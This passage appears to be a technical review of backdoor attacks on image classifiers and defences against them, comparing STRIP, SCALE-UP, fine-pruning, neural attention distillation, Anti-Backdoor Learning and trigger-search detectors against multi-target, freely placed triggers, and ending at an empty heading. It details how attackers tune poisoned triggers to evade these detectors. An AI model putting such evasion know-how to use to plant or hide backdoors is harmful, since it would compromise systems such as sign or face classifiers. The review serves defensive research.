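Suppose the trigger is a small checkerboard of white (255) and black (0) pixels on a handwritten digit, and STRIP blends the picture equally with another digit. The corners of MNIST pictures are black, so in a corner the white trigger pixels become 127.5 and the black ones stay at 0. The checkerboard is dimmer but intact. In the middle, white strokes from the other digit cross it. A black trigger pixel under a stroke becomes 127.5, the same as a white trigger pixel over the background, and the pattern breaks up differently in every blend. The model's predictions become less certain, so the entropy rises and STRIP passes the picture. The model then classifies the unblended picture, in which the trigger is intact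 and works.

Blending in clean pictures disturbs a trigger in the middle because their objects tend to be there too. The object in the trigger's own picture can't interfere, since an opaque trigger covers it. Position should therefore matter most when the pictures share a plain background, as pictures of digits do. Photographs have varied backgrounds, so blending should also disturb a trigger in the corner of a photograph.

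### STRIP against MTTA

Harikumar and colleagues ran STRIP on the CIFAR-10 model with seven targets and 8 × 8 triggers. STRIP let through 99.40% of the pictures with a trigger, according to *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*. The paper plots the entropies only for class 6, "frog", one of the seven targets, and doesn't make clear whether the 99.40% is also for that target alone.

The threshold was meant to flag 1% of clean pictures but flagged only 0.02%, presumably because their entropies didn't follow the normal distribution that the calculation assumes. A looser threshold would have caught more triggers, but the entropies of clean and triggered pictures overlap so much in the plot that no threshold would separate them well.

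The trigger's position over the main object can't easily explain a miss rate this high. MTTA's triggers can lie anywhere, so if STRIP failed only on those over the object, it should have caught many of those near the edges. Objects in CIFAR-10 often fill most of the picture, which may account for some of the misses. The trigger patterns may also contribute. Blending could blur the small differences between the seven patches of random colours, as a camera could, so that the model's predictions vary between truck and frog.

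There is also evidence that STRIP can detect a trigger that moves. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested STRIP on several CIFAR-10 attacks and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random picture with a trigger looks more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. STRIP scored 0.989 on BadNets and 0.971 on a physical attack whose trigger can change position and appearance. It did no better than guessing on WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture, and on ISSBA, which makes a new, nearly invisible trigger for each picture.

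STRIP missed almost no triggered images in Gao and colleagues' test with ten targets, but it missed almost all of them in Harikumar and colleagues' test with seven. The two tests also differed in network, trigger patterns and trigger placement. Running STRIP on the MTTA network with the same seven patches fixed in one corner would show how much of the failure is due to free placement.

Salem and colleagues also report that c-BaN, their trigger generator, gets past STRIP, but they prepared it for the test by halving the strength of the triggers during training, so that blending would disturb them more. On MNIST, they also moved the triggers to the middle of the image, where they would overlap the digits. The entropies of clean and triggered pictures then overlapped, but only for some target classes, and the published plots show the classes that worked best. An attacker who needs one particular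 class may still be caught. Salem and colleagues point out that c-BaN can produce a new trigger for the same picture and class each time, so an attacker can keep trying until one passes. This works only if nobody reacts to the rejected attempts.

An attacker can also train the model to give high-entropy predictions for blended pictures that contain the trigger. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the entropies for clean and triggered pictures became similar. But the entropies for clean pictures were now always above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, so a defender would notice something wrong while setting the threshold.

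### Finding the trigger first

If blending destroys the trigger, a defender could try to locate the trigger first and protect it. Harikumar and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM, which uses the model's gradients to draw a heat map of the image regions that most influenced its answer. They turned the hottest regions into a mask that controlled the blending.

In the example, the heat map highlighted the trigger, and detection improved greatly. At a threshold that flags 1% of clean pictures, the combined method missed 30.35% of pictures with a trigger. That is still too many for a classifier that controls a lock or a car, because the attack itself works almost every time.

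The result also depended heavily on which layer of the network the heat map came from. Harikumar and colleagues report the result for the best layer, layer 3. A real defender has no pictures with the trigger for comparing layers, so the 30.35% is probably optimistic.

Februus, another defence, uses the same kind of heat map to clean the picture instead of judging it. If a region has enough influence, Februus cuts it out, fills the hole with a neutral colour and has a second neural network paint in something plausible. The model then classifies the repaired picture. Salem and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10:

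| Backdoor | Attack success after Februus |
|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 0.25% |
| c-BaN | 72% |
| Random Backdoor | 80.5% |
| BaN | 81.7% |

All three of their attacks had worked about 100% of the time before.

It isn't obvious why Februus did so badly. It searches each picture afresh, so a moving trigger shouldn't be a problem, and Salem and colleagues' heat maps show that the models focus on the triggers. The cut-off for suspicious influence has to suit the task, and it may not have suited these models. The Februus training code wasn't available, so Salem and colleagues used the published models and couldn't train a version for their own triggers.

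### When the true class selects the target

All-to-X backdoors may also escape STRIP because the model's answer depends on both the trigger and what the picture shows. Blending interferes with recognising the picture, wherever the trigger lies.

The all-to-all backdoor that moves every class on by one turns a cat with the trigger into a deer, and a ship into a truck. If STRIP blends the cat with a ship, the result contains features of both, so the model may give deer and truck a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is then 1, the same as for the clean cat in the table, even if the trigger survives the blending intact.

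The effect should grow with the number of targets. With the three groups used earlier, the cat shares its target with airplanes, automobiles and birds, so about 40% of randomly drawn pictures would leave the target unchanged. In an all-to-all backdoor, only the roughly 10% that are also cats would do so. The argument requires the model to be uncertain about each blend. If it recognized one blend as a cat and the next as a ship, both with high confidence, the entropies would stay low and STRIP would flag the picture.

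The published tests don't quite cover this case, so the argument remains unconfirmed. Wang and colleagues tried six defences against all-to-X attacks, but not STRIP. The closest test is by Gao and colleagues, who planted a backdoor meant to make a model classify pictures from seven CIFAR-10 classes as horses without affecting ships and trucks. It worked on 98.2% of pictures from the seven source classes, compared with 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of pictures with and without the trigger still had different distributions, so a defender who had some examples with the trigger might have told them apart. Without such examples, Gao and colleagues consider STRIP ineffective against backdoors of this kind. The test supports the idea that dependence on the source class is a problem, but their model had only one target, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding more.

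### Scaling the picture or the model

SCALE-UP disturbs the picture without blending. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum brightness, and counts how often the model's answer stays the same:

SPC = number of scaled copies with the original label / number of scaled copies.

Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is the fraction of a picture's scaled copies that keep its original label. With five copies, a clean picture of a cat might still be labeled a cat when its pixel values are multiplied by 3, but get other labels at higher multiples as it bleaches out, which gives an SPC of 1/5 = 0.2. A cat picture with a truck trigger might be labeled a truck all five times and score 1. SCALE-UP flags pictures that score above a chosen threshold. It needs only the predicted labels, so a customer can use it on a model behind a web service, whereas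 STRIP also needs the probabilities. Some clean classes are naturally stable under scaling, but the defender can correct for that with a few clean pictures per class.

Guo and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting, meaning the model has learned the trigger so thoroughly that it also recognises an exaggerated version. They prove this for a simplified model of a network, as the number of poisoned pictures approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers poison a far smaller share of the pictures, so the proof makes the explanation plausible but doesn't guarantee that the method works.

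*IBD-PSC* (2024) describes a similar test that scales the model instead of the picture. It amplifies the parameters of some batch normalisation layers, which adjust the range of the network's internal signals. The model's confidence stays high on pictures with a trigger and drops on clean ones. The defender needs access to the model's weights to run this test.

When a backdoor has several targets, how well these methods work depends on how it selects the target class. In an all-to-X backdoor, the target depends on the picture's true class, so the model still needs the features of that class, and scaling damages them. Wang and colleagues amplified the batch normalisation layers of such models and found that predictions on pictures with the trigger stayed stable only when there was one target. They conclude that the model overfits less to the trigger as targets are added. When each class has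 its own trigger, as in One-to-N, the true class doesn't matter and the overfitting remains, so they expect these methods to keep much of their effect.

MTTA belongs to the second group, which should make it easier to detect, but its random colours could make SCALE-UP miss it. An 8 × 8 colour patch has 192 values. If they are spread evenly between zero and full brightness, multiplying by 5 pushes about 80% of them to the maximum, and multiplying by 11 leaves only about 17 below it. All seven patches then become nearly white squares. The model might respond to all of them as the same trigger, or as no trigger, and its prediction would change as it does for a clean image. A black and white checkerboard doesn't have this problem because scaling doesn't change either colour. IBD-PSC doesn't alter the pixels, so it seems more likely to work against MTTA. Harikumar and colleagues tested neither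 method.

### Flipping and shrinking

The simplest defence alters every incoming picture without trying to recognise triggers. Li and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the defender mirror each picture, or shrink it slightly and add a black margin of random width, before the model classifies it. This requires no clean pictures and no access to the model.

The defence relies on the trigger working in only one place. Mirroring the image or shrinking it by four pixels stopped the ordinary BadNets attack almost completely. Mirroring lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, while shrinking by four pixels lowered it by 4.3 points on one network and 2.7 on the other. After shrinking by two pixels, the attack still worked 22.7% and 14.9% of the time on the two networks. Neither change helps if the attacker varied the trigger's placement during training, as Li and colleagues did in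 their stronger version of the attack.

Triggers whose position varied during training also kept working in Salem and colleagues' tests. After the images were mirrored, Random Backdoor with one target still succeeded 93.4% of the time, and c-BaN with all ten targets succeeded 88.6% of the time. Halving the images' resolution and then enlarging them again reduced these rates to 57.4% and 66.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 15 points.

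They also tried an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean pictures, hoping it would leave the trigger out of its copy. It worked well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered c-BaN's success by only 25% and reduced clean accuracy by 4.8%. Li and colleagues had used an autoencoder against a fixed BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 and cut the attack's success from 100% to less than 3%.

MTTA may not survive mirroring, which turns its patch of random colours into a different pattern. Its training teaches the model to recognise seven fixed patterns in any position, but not necessarily their mirror images. Random Backdoor doesn't have this problem, because mirrored noise is still noise. Shrinking a 32-pixel picture by four pixels also changes MTTA's trigger, from an 8 × 8 patch to a smoothed 7 × 7 one. Harikumar and colleagues moved their triggers up and down but report no test of mirroring or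 shrinking, so this simple defence may work better against MTTA than its reputation for working in any position suggests. An attacker who expected the defence could choose symmetrical triggers or, like Li and colleagues, mirror and shrink the poisoned pictures during training.

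## Does repairing the model or filtering its training remove the backdoor?

A defender with some clean pictures can try to repair a model without finding the trigger or knowing which classes are targets. Repair seems promising against MTTA because it doesn't need one class to stand out. A defender who trains the model can also try to keep the backdoor out by treating suspicious training pictures differently.

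### Fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a defence on this finding in *Fine-Pruning*. The defender runs clean pictures through the model, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. They stop when accuracy on clean pictures falls below a chosen limit.

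Four invented neurons show the idea:

| Neuron | Average activity, clean pictures | Average activity, pictures with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| D | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The defender has no pictures with the trigger, so they see only the activity on clean pictures. Removing A changes nothing, removing B disables the backdoor, and removing C begins to damage normal classification, at which point the defender stops.

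After pruning, the defender fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on clean pictures, which restores some of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove the backdoor, because training changes a neuron's weights only when the neuron is active. Clean pictures hardly activate B, so its weights stay almost the same.

Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on a face recognition network. On a speech network, it reduced the rate from 77% to 2%, while fine-tuning alone left it at 43.5%. The speech backdoor was all-to-all, making the network label each spoken digit as the next one. Having many targets is therefore not enough to defeat fine-pruning.

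Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker who controls the training can get around pruning by making the backdoor use the same neurons as normal classification. On the face network, pruning alone then reduced clean accuracy to below 23% before it stopped the attack. But fine-tuning removed that backdoor completely, because clean pictures activated the neurons it depended on.

Harikumar and colleagues pruned the CIFAR-10 model with seven targets and 8 × 8 triggers. Clean accuracy and attack success both stayed high until almost no neurons were left, then fell together. *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks* suggests two reasons why such repairs fail: the trigger's features may overlap with those of clean pictures, or the defender may have too few pictures to separate them. Overlapping features would explain why both rates fell together.

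However, Harikumar and colleagues describe pruning but no fine-tuning afterwards. If the backdoor shares its neurons with normal classification, fine-tuning is the step that should help. Their test shows that pruning alone fails against MTTA, but provides little evidence about the full defence, which includes fine-tuning.

Pruning can also fail against much simpler backdoors. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested fine-pruning on an ordinary BadNets attack with one target, and the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time. They suspect that the last convolutional layer of their network had too few neurons for some to handle clean images and others the trigger. Fine-pruning didn't stop Marksman either. Doan and colleagues found that attack success fell considerably less than clean accuracy, no matter how many neurons they removed.

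### Neural attention distillation

Li and colleagues' own defence, neural attention distillation (NAD), uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean pictures and keeps it fixed as the teacher. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same pictures while also learning to match how the teacher's activity is distributed across each picture.

For each position (i, j) in a layer, NAD adds up the squared activity of all the channels:

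A(i, j) = Σ_c F_c(i, j)².

The result is an attention map, which shows where the layer responds strongly but not which channels respond. The student minimises

classification error + β · Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖,

where A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps, the sum runs over several layers, and β sets how much the maps matter. Dividing each map by its own length means that only the pattern counts, not the overall strength.

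The student usually ended up better than the teacher, even though the teacher could still have some of the backdoor. Across six single-target attacks, fine-tuning alone reduced the average attack success rate from 99.0% to 37.4%, and NAD reduced it to 7.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The defender needed 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

The attention maps seem to be essential. When Li and colleagues made the student match the activity of each channel separately, the BadNets attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% when the student matched the maps. They attribute this to clean pictures barely activating the backdoor's neurons, so that matching each channel separately does little to change them, whereas a map combines all the channels.

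NAD also reduced the success rate of an all-to-all attack, which makes the model label each class as the next one, from 79% to 9.7%. But Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

NAD was only partly successful against MTTA. In Harikumar and colleagues' test, it reduced attack success from 100% to 55.09%, but clean accuracy also fell from 94.39% to 90.01%. The repaired model correctly classified only 47.7% of the images with a trigger.

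The two figures add up to more than 100%, so if both come from the same pictures, some answers must have counted as both correct and a success for the attack. This happens when a picture already belongs to the target class. If a tenth of the pictures did, as we would expect if the triggers were assigned at random, the backdoor still worked on about half of the others. A backdoor that works half the time is still dangerous, for example if it makes a car misread stop signs.

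The number of targets may not be the cause. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues tested NAD on single-target attacks, using the same kind of network as Harikumar and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. NAD reduced the success rate of BadNets from 88.9% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 83.9% to 57.3% on GTSRB, and it left another patch attack on CIFAR-10 at 99.8%. So 55% is within the range that NAD produces for single-target backdoors.

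MTTA's random colours could also help its backdoor survive. Li and colleagues found that ordinary changes to the training pictures, such as cutting out small squares, weaken a backdoor only when the result resembles the trigger. A black margin might resemble part of a black and white checkerboard, but not a patch of random colours.

### Filtering the training pictures

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) starts earlier, when the defender has a poisoned dataset and trains the model themselves. It assumes that a network learns the backdoor faster than it learns the real classes. So the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, should drop fastest on the poisoned pictures during the first rounds of training. ABL sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, and later trains the network to unlearn them by raising its loss on them.

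The assumption makes sense for a backdoor with one target, because "a white square means truck" is a much simpler rule than anything that separates cats from dogs. But in an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class, so the network can't learn the backdoor before it learns the classes. In their 2025 study of all-to-X attacks, Wang and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned pictures dropped quickly only when there was one target. With ten targets, it was higher than the loss on clean pictures.

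The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B) relies on the same difference in speed. It briefly trains one network, the victim, on the poisoned data and uses it to separate suspicious pictures from those that seem trustworthy. A second network, the beneficiary, trains on the trustworthy ones. V&B later adds the suspicious pictures without their labels, so the beneficiary can learn what they look like without learning the attacker's labels.

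If each class has its own trigger, the true class doesn't matter, and ABL's assumption should hold much better. MTTA's triggers seem to be easier to learn than the classes, so ABL might work if an attacker put such triggers into a dataset. It is no use to the buyer of a finished model.

### Six defences against all-to-X attacks

Wang and colleagues tested ABL, V&B, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC on the same backdoors. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, poisoned 5% of the images with a 3 × 3 pixel white square as the trigger, and repeated each experiment five times. The attacks had one, two, five, eight or ten target classes.

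SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC only detect pictures with a trigger, so Wang and colleagues used each to pick out 1% of the training pictures and then applied ABL's unlearning. For Neural Cleanse, they pasted the recovered trigger onto clean pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the model further. They could then judge all six defences by how often the attack still worked.

With one target, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time without a defence, and every defence reduced this to less than 12.1%. No defence was reliable against several targets, and attack success stayed above 70% in half of the settings. The change was clearest with V&B, after which the attack still succeeded 0.7% of the time with one target, 4.6% with two, 58.9% with five and about 85% with eight or ten.

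In further tests, Wang and colleagues poisoned fewer pictures. These are the success rates of attacks with ordinary target mappings after five of the defences:

| Defence | Poisoning rate | 2 targets | 8 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 81.7% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.6% | 30.3% | 73.8% | 68.1% |
| IBD-PSC | 0.6% | 17.1% | 57.4% | 63.9% |
| SCALE-UP | 0.6% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 57.4% |
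| Fine-pruning | 0.6% | 55.6% | 63.8% | 44.6% |
| ABL | 0.6% | 68.5% | 45.6% | 44.1% |

The poisoning rates differ slightly, so the first row only roughly shows how well the attacks worked without a defence. Neural Cleanse and IBD-PSC did much worse with eight or ten targets than with two, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts, but ABL did better with more targets. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, ABL reduced attack success to below 4% for every number of targets from two to ten.

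This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ABL fails because extra targets make the backdoor slower to learn. Perhaps the network learns a backdoor only weakly from so few pictures per target, so almost any unlearning removes it. The poisoning rate seems to matter at least as much to ABL as the number of targets.

Wang and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each failure. Neural Cleanse recovered triggers of similar size for all classes whenever there was more than one target, so it found no outlier and had nothing to remove. IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP failed because the model overfitted less to the trigger. Fine-pruning works only if the backdoor uses separate neurons, but an all-to-X backdoor must first recognise what is in the picture, probably using the ordinary neurons.

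These explanations are plausible, but the settings may have made some defences look weaker than they are. Wang and colleagues lowered ABL's learning rate in the unlearning stage because the official setting damaged clean accuracy too much. For fine-pruning, they removed 20% of the channels in the network's second layer, whereas Liu and colleagues had to remove between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer before their backdoors failed. The same settings worked against backdoors with one target, so the comparison between one and several targets is still useful. But it doesn't show that a stronger repair would fail, and both fine-pruning and NAD had removed most of an all-to-all backdoor in earlier tests.

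An attacker can also choose the mapping to make the backdoor harder to remove. In 58 of 72 settings, the attack succeeded more often after the defence with the mapping based on class similarity than with the ordinary mapping. The average gain in success rate ranged from 5.7 percentage points with two targets to 13.5 with ten.

### Do separate triggers make a backdoor easier to remove?

Wang and colleagues see a backdoor with a separate trigger for each class as several single-target attacks, so they expect it to be easier to remove than an all-to-X backdoor. They tested this by running IBD-PSC with unlearning on both kinds, using One-to-N as the attack with separate triggers.

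After the defence, One-to-N succeeded less than 40% of the time, whether it had two, five, eight or ten targets. The all-to-X attack succeeded 5.9% of the time with two targets, 43.0% with five, 51.6% with eight and 72.5% with ten. The standard deviations with five and eight targets were about 35 points, so the defence must have worked well in some runs and badly in others.

These figures may overstate how well IBD-PSC works. One-to-N is a weak attack when it has many targets, and in Yin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 it failed about half the time even without a defence. Wang and colleagues compare the two attacks only after the defence, so it is unclear how much IBD-PSC lowered the success rate. A success rate of just under 40% would also be far too high for a repaired model.

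MTTA has separate triggers too, yet it defeated Neural Cleanse, STRIP and pruning, and NAD removed only about half of its effect. This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two groups tested different defences:

- Wang and colleagues' evidence on separate triggers comes from IBD-PSC alone, which Harikumar and colleagues did not try on MTTA.
- Many targets can defeat Neural Cleanse even if each trigger is an ordinary single-target one.
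- The One-to-N patches differed in strength, while MTTA's differ in their random colours and can lie anywhere in the picture.
- In the One-to-N test, 5% of the training pictures were poisoned. For MTTA on CIFAR-10, it was 10% of each batch.

The claim that separate triggers amount to several single-target attacks describes well what the network has to learn, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular defence will work, because that also depends on whether the defence handles each trigger separately. Settling the question for MTTA would require running IBD-PSC and complete fine-pruning both on it and on a model with just one of its seven triggers.

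### Repair without a known target

Amula and colleagues (ICCV 2025) also train the model further on clean pictures, but they look at how a trigger changes a picture's activations inside the model. We can treat a picture's activations in the last convolutional layer as a point in space. Pictures of cats cluster around one point, the cat prototype, and pictures of trucks cluster around another. A trigger that targets the truck class moves a cat picture's point away from the cat cluster and towards the truck cluster.

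If P_c is the prototype of the picture's true class and P_t that of the target, the direction to avoid is

V_c = P_t − P_c.

Let h(x) be the picture's activations and L_p = ‖h(x) − P_c‖² its squared distance from its own prototype. The defence then minimises

classification error + λ · cos(∇L_p, V_c).

The gradient ∇L_p points from the prototype towards the picture, so the cosine is large when the picture has moved towards the target. Suppose the cat prototype is at (0, 0) and the truck prototype is at (10, 0). A cat at (3, 1) has a cosine of 3/√10, or about 0.95. A cat at (1, 3) is equally far from its prototype, but its cosine is only about 0.32, so the penalty is much smaller.

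The basic version needs to know the target class. Amula and colleagues use Neural Cleanse to find it, which would fail with MTTA. Another version treats every class as the target in turn, changing class every three rounds of training on CIFAR-10, so there is no need to identify suspicious classes. It requires only the model and a small set of clean pictures.

They tested this version on a BadNets attack that shifted every class to the next one. Attack success fell from 85.06% to 1.04%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.58% to 91.17%. The basic version did about as well when they gave it the attacker's exact mapping, reducing attack success to 1.75%. A third version, which relies on a recovered trigger, left attack success at 30.15% and reduced clean accuracy to 63.22%. The paper describes these figures as CIFAR-10 results in one place and as averages over several datasets in another.

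Amula and colleagues conclude that the version of the repair that works without a known target can handle arbitrary mappings, but the only multi-target mapping they report results for is the one that shifts each class to the next. The repair can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. On a face recognition model with sunglasses as the trigger, it reduced attack success from 86.19% to 1.67%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.33% to 63.33%.

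Having many classes is also a problem, because each class needs at least one round of training as the supposed target. CIFAR-100 takes 100 rounds, and the YouTube Faces model would need 1,283. Amula and colleagues suggest trying only the classes that Neural Cleanse ranks as most suspicious, which saves time but could miss many of MTTA's 384 targets.

The full version is still worth trying on MTTA. Each MTTA trigger should push pictures towards one of the target prototypes, wherever the patch lies, and the defence covers all those directions without having to locate the patch. Amula and colleagues report no test with separate triggers for each class or with triggers that appear in different positions.

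## Can testing recovered triggers on other images expose the backdoor?

Harikumar and colleagues built the Multi-Target Defense (MTD) to detect models like MTTA's. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for triggers. It then pastes a trigger found on one picture onto others and checks whether the model puts them all in the same class, whereas Neural Cleanse compares trigger sizes across classes.

In a clean model, a small change to a cat picture can usually make the model classify it as a truck, but the same change may not work on another cat picture. A backdoor adds a shortcut to the truck class that works from every picture. Suppose one cat picture has to move a distance of 5 to cross into the truck class and another has to move 7 in a different direction, but the backdoor lets both cross by moving 2 in the same direction. A search for the smallest change then finds nearly the same pattern from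 either picture, and that pattern works on most other pictures too.

The search doesn't recover the trigger from every picture. A cat that already looks a little like a truck might have to move a distance of only 1 to be classified as one, so the search finds a change that works only for that cat instead of the trigger. *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks* expects this to happen for some pictures in any backdoored model, so MTD runs the search from several pictures.

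*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier detector based on the same idea. It computes one change that works on many images and a separate change for each image. The shared change should resemble the separate ones when they push images towards a backdoor's target class, because both use the shortcut.

### One patch that makes every answer agree

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, had already used the shortcut to detect backdoors with a single target. Their Scalable Trojan Scanner (STS) looks for one small patch that makes the model give the same answer to every picture. It minimises

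Σ ‖f(x′_j) − f(x′_k)‖ + λ · |α|,

where x′_j is picture j with the patch, f(x′_j) is the list of class probabilities for it, and the sum runs over all pairs of pictures. The second term adds up the patch's opacity over all its pixels, which keeps the patch small. No target class appears in the formula, so a single search covers all the classes, and the pictures don't need labels. STS took about two hours to check ten GTSRB models, while Neural Cleanse took more than nine.

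STS then pastes the patch onto the pictures and computes the entropy, H, of the predicted classes. It uses the same formula as STRIP, but pᵢ is now the share of all the pictures that the model puts in class i, rather than the probability of class i for one picture. H is 0 if every picture goes to the same class, and at most 3.32 bits with ten classes or 5.43 with 43.

To test STS, Harikumar and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored models on each of two collections. Each backdoored model had one target class and one patch of random colours that worked in any position. These are the lowest and highest scores in each group:

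| Collection | STS entropy, clean | STS entropy, backdoored | Neural Cleanse index, clean | Neural Cleanse index, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 4.85 to 5.04 | 0 to 0.011 | 0.73 to 23.30 | 11.64 to 71.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.55 to 3.32 | 0 to 0.010 | 0.68 to 2.56 | 22.98 to 244.94 |

STS separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.0 on both collections. Neural Cleanse scored 0.68 on GTSRB and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. It missed none of the 100 backdoored models, since all of them had an index far above its threshold of 2, so its lower scores must come from false alarms. An F1 score of 0.68 means it flagged about 47 of the 50 clean GTSRB models.

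The triggers in this test worked from any position but targeted only one class. Neural Cleanse found every backdoor, which is direct evidence that free placement alone doesn't prevent it from detecting one. The many false alarms on GTSRB also make it less surprising that Neural Cleanse later flagged all four clean models in the MTTA test.

STS doesn't always recover the attacker's patch. Harikumar and colleagues ran the search on ten GTSRB models with 2 × 2 triggers, using 50 random starting points for each model. The patches it found usually fell into four to six groups, and only some looked like the real trigger, though all worked equally well. A detector can use any of them, but a defender who blocks one leaves the others working.

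When a backdoor has several targets, STS still finds only one patch per search, so it can identify at most one target class. It flagged all eight backdoored MTTA models, but it also flagged the clean models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so its F1 score on each of those datasets is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

STS raised no false alarms on 50 clean CIFAR-10 models in 2020. Harikumar and colleagues attribute its later false alarms to the larger size of the newer CIFAR-10 network. The 2020 models had only two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and classified just 67% of clean pictures correctly. But the MNIST network in the MTTA test is just as small, so size can't be the whole explanation. *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks* also says that STS fails when it has too few pictures to search on. A patch that gives 20 pictures the same prediction is much easier to find than one that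 does so for 2,000, and STS scores the patch on the same pictures it used for the search.

### A separate search for each picture and class

MTD avoids this by splitting the defender's clean pictures into two sets, one for finding triggers and one for testing them. It works as follows:

1. Take a picture from the first set and choose a class other than its own.
2. Choose a rectangular region, the mask, that is a quarter as high and a quarter as wide as the picture.
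3. Change the pixels inside the mask until the model puts the picture in the chosen class. The change is the recovered trigger.
4. Paste the recovered trigger onto every picture in the second set and compute the entropy of the predicted classes.
5. If the entropy is at or below a threshold, mark the chosen class as a target.

MTD repeats this for every class and many images. It marks a class if any trigger recovered for that class has low entropy, and it calls the model backdoored if it marks any class.

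Suppose MTD starts from a picture of a cat in a model with ten classes and searches for a trigger for each of the other nine. The trigger for "truck" sends 95 of 100 test pictures to "truck" and one each to five other classes. The entropy of these predictions is 0.40 bits, so "truck" is probably a target. The trigger for "horse" works on the original cat, but it sends only 20 of the test pictures to "horse" and spreads the other 80 evenly over the remaining classes. The entropy is then 3.26 bits, close to the maximum, so this change is ordinary.

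This calculation doesn't depend on the other classes. So if seven out of ten classes are targets, MTD should find seven low entropies, and it should still work if all ten are targets.

The method requires many searches. A single picture from YouTube Faces needs 1,282. Harikumar and colleagues mention between 20 and 128 searches, depending on the dataset, presumably per class. Even 20 per class would mean more than 25,000 searches for YouTube Faces, and each could raise a false alarm.

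The way MTD records a trigger may also reduce its accuracy. Its formula defines the recovered trigger as the changed pixels minus the original ones. If a pixel in the cat picture goes from 200 to 40, the trigger stores −160. Adding this to a pixel of 100 in another picture gives −60, which becomes 0, while the attacker's opaque patch would show 40. Copying the new pixel values instead would avoid the problem. The error can't matter much on CIFAR-10, where MTD found every target even with a very strict threshold.

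### Setting the threshold

MTD takes its threshold from STS. Assume that a real trigger sends at least a share 1 − δ of the pictures to its target class, where δ is small. The entropy then has two parts. One measures the uncertainty about whether a picture goes to the target at all. The other measures where the remaining share δ goes, and it is largest when these pictures spread evenly over the other C − 1 classes. Together they give an upper limit for a real trigger:

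H ≤ −(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂ δ + δ log₂(C − 1)

= −(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂(δ / (C − 1)).

STS uses thresholds of 0.1125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1347 for GTSRB, which correspond to δ = 0.01. MTD uses δ = 0.1, which raises the threshold for ten classes to 0.137 + 0.649, or about 0.79 bits.

The formula guarantees that every trigger that works on at least 90% of pictures falls below the threshold. It doesn't guarantee the reverse. Much weaker patterns can also have a low entropy, particularly in models with many classes:

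| Classes | Threshold at δ = 0.1 | A weaker pattern that also passes | Its entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 80% to one class, 20% to another | 0.72 |
| 43 | 1.01 | 50% to one class, 50% to another | 1.00 |
| 1,283 | 1.50 | 50% to one class, 25% each to two others | 1.50 |

MTD would therefore mark a class in a traffic-sign model if the recovered pattern sent half of all signs to one speed limit and half to another.

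*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) derives a threshold without assuming how well the trigger works. The researchers wanted to check models with only two classes, such as a classifier that diagnoses a disease, where comparing classes doesn't help even if the backdoor has only one target. For each picture, their method finds a smallest change that fools the model, then measures how often that change also fools it on another picture of the same class. They call the average over all pictures the expected transferability, or ET.

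For two random pictures, let M be the probability that each picture's change also works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, only one of the two changes transfers, so it contributes half on average. This gives

ET = M + (1 − M − N) / 2 = 1/2 + (M − N) / 2.

ET is therefore above one half exactly when M is greater than N. If 90% of pairs transfer both ways and 4% neither way, ET is 0.93. If 5% transfer both ways and 80% neither way, ET is about 0.13.

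In a clean model, N should be greater than M. A change that works on two pictures usually has to be larger than the smallest change for either, so the smallest change for one picture rarely works on the other. In a backdoored model, both pictures can use the trigger, and M should be close to 1. Xiang and colleagues prove that M stays below one half in a clean model, but only for a simplified classifier. For real networks, they rely on experiments showing that one change for many pictures has to be much larger than a change for a single picture. The one-half threshold doesn't rise with the number of classes.

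### Twelve models

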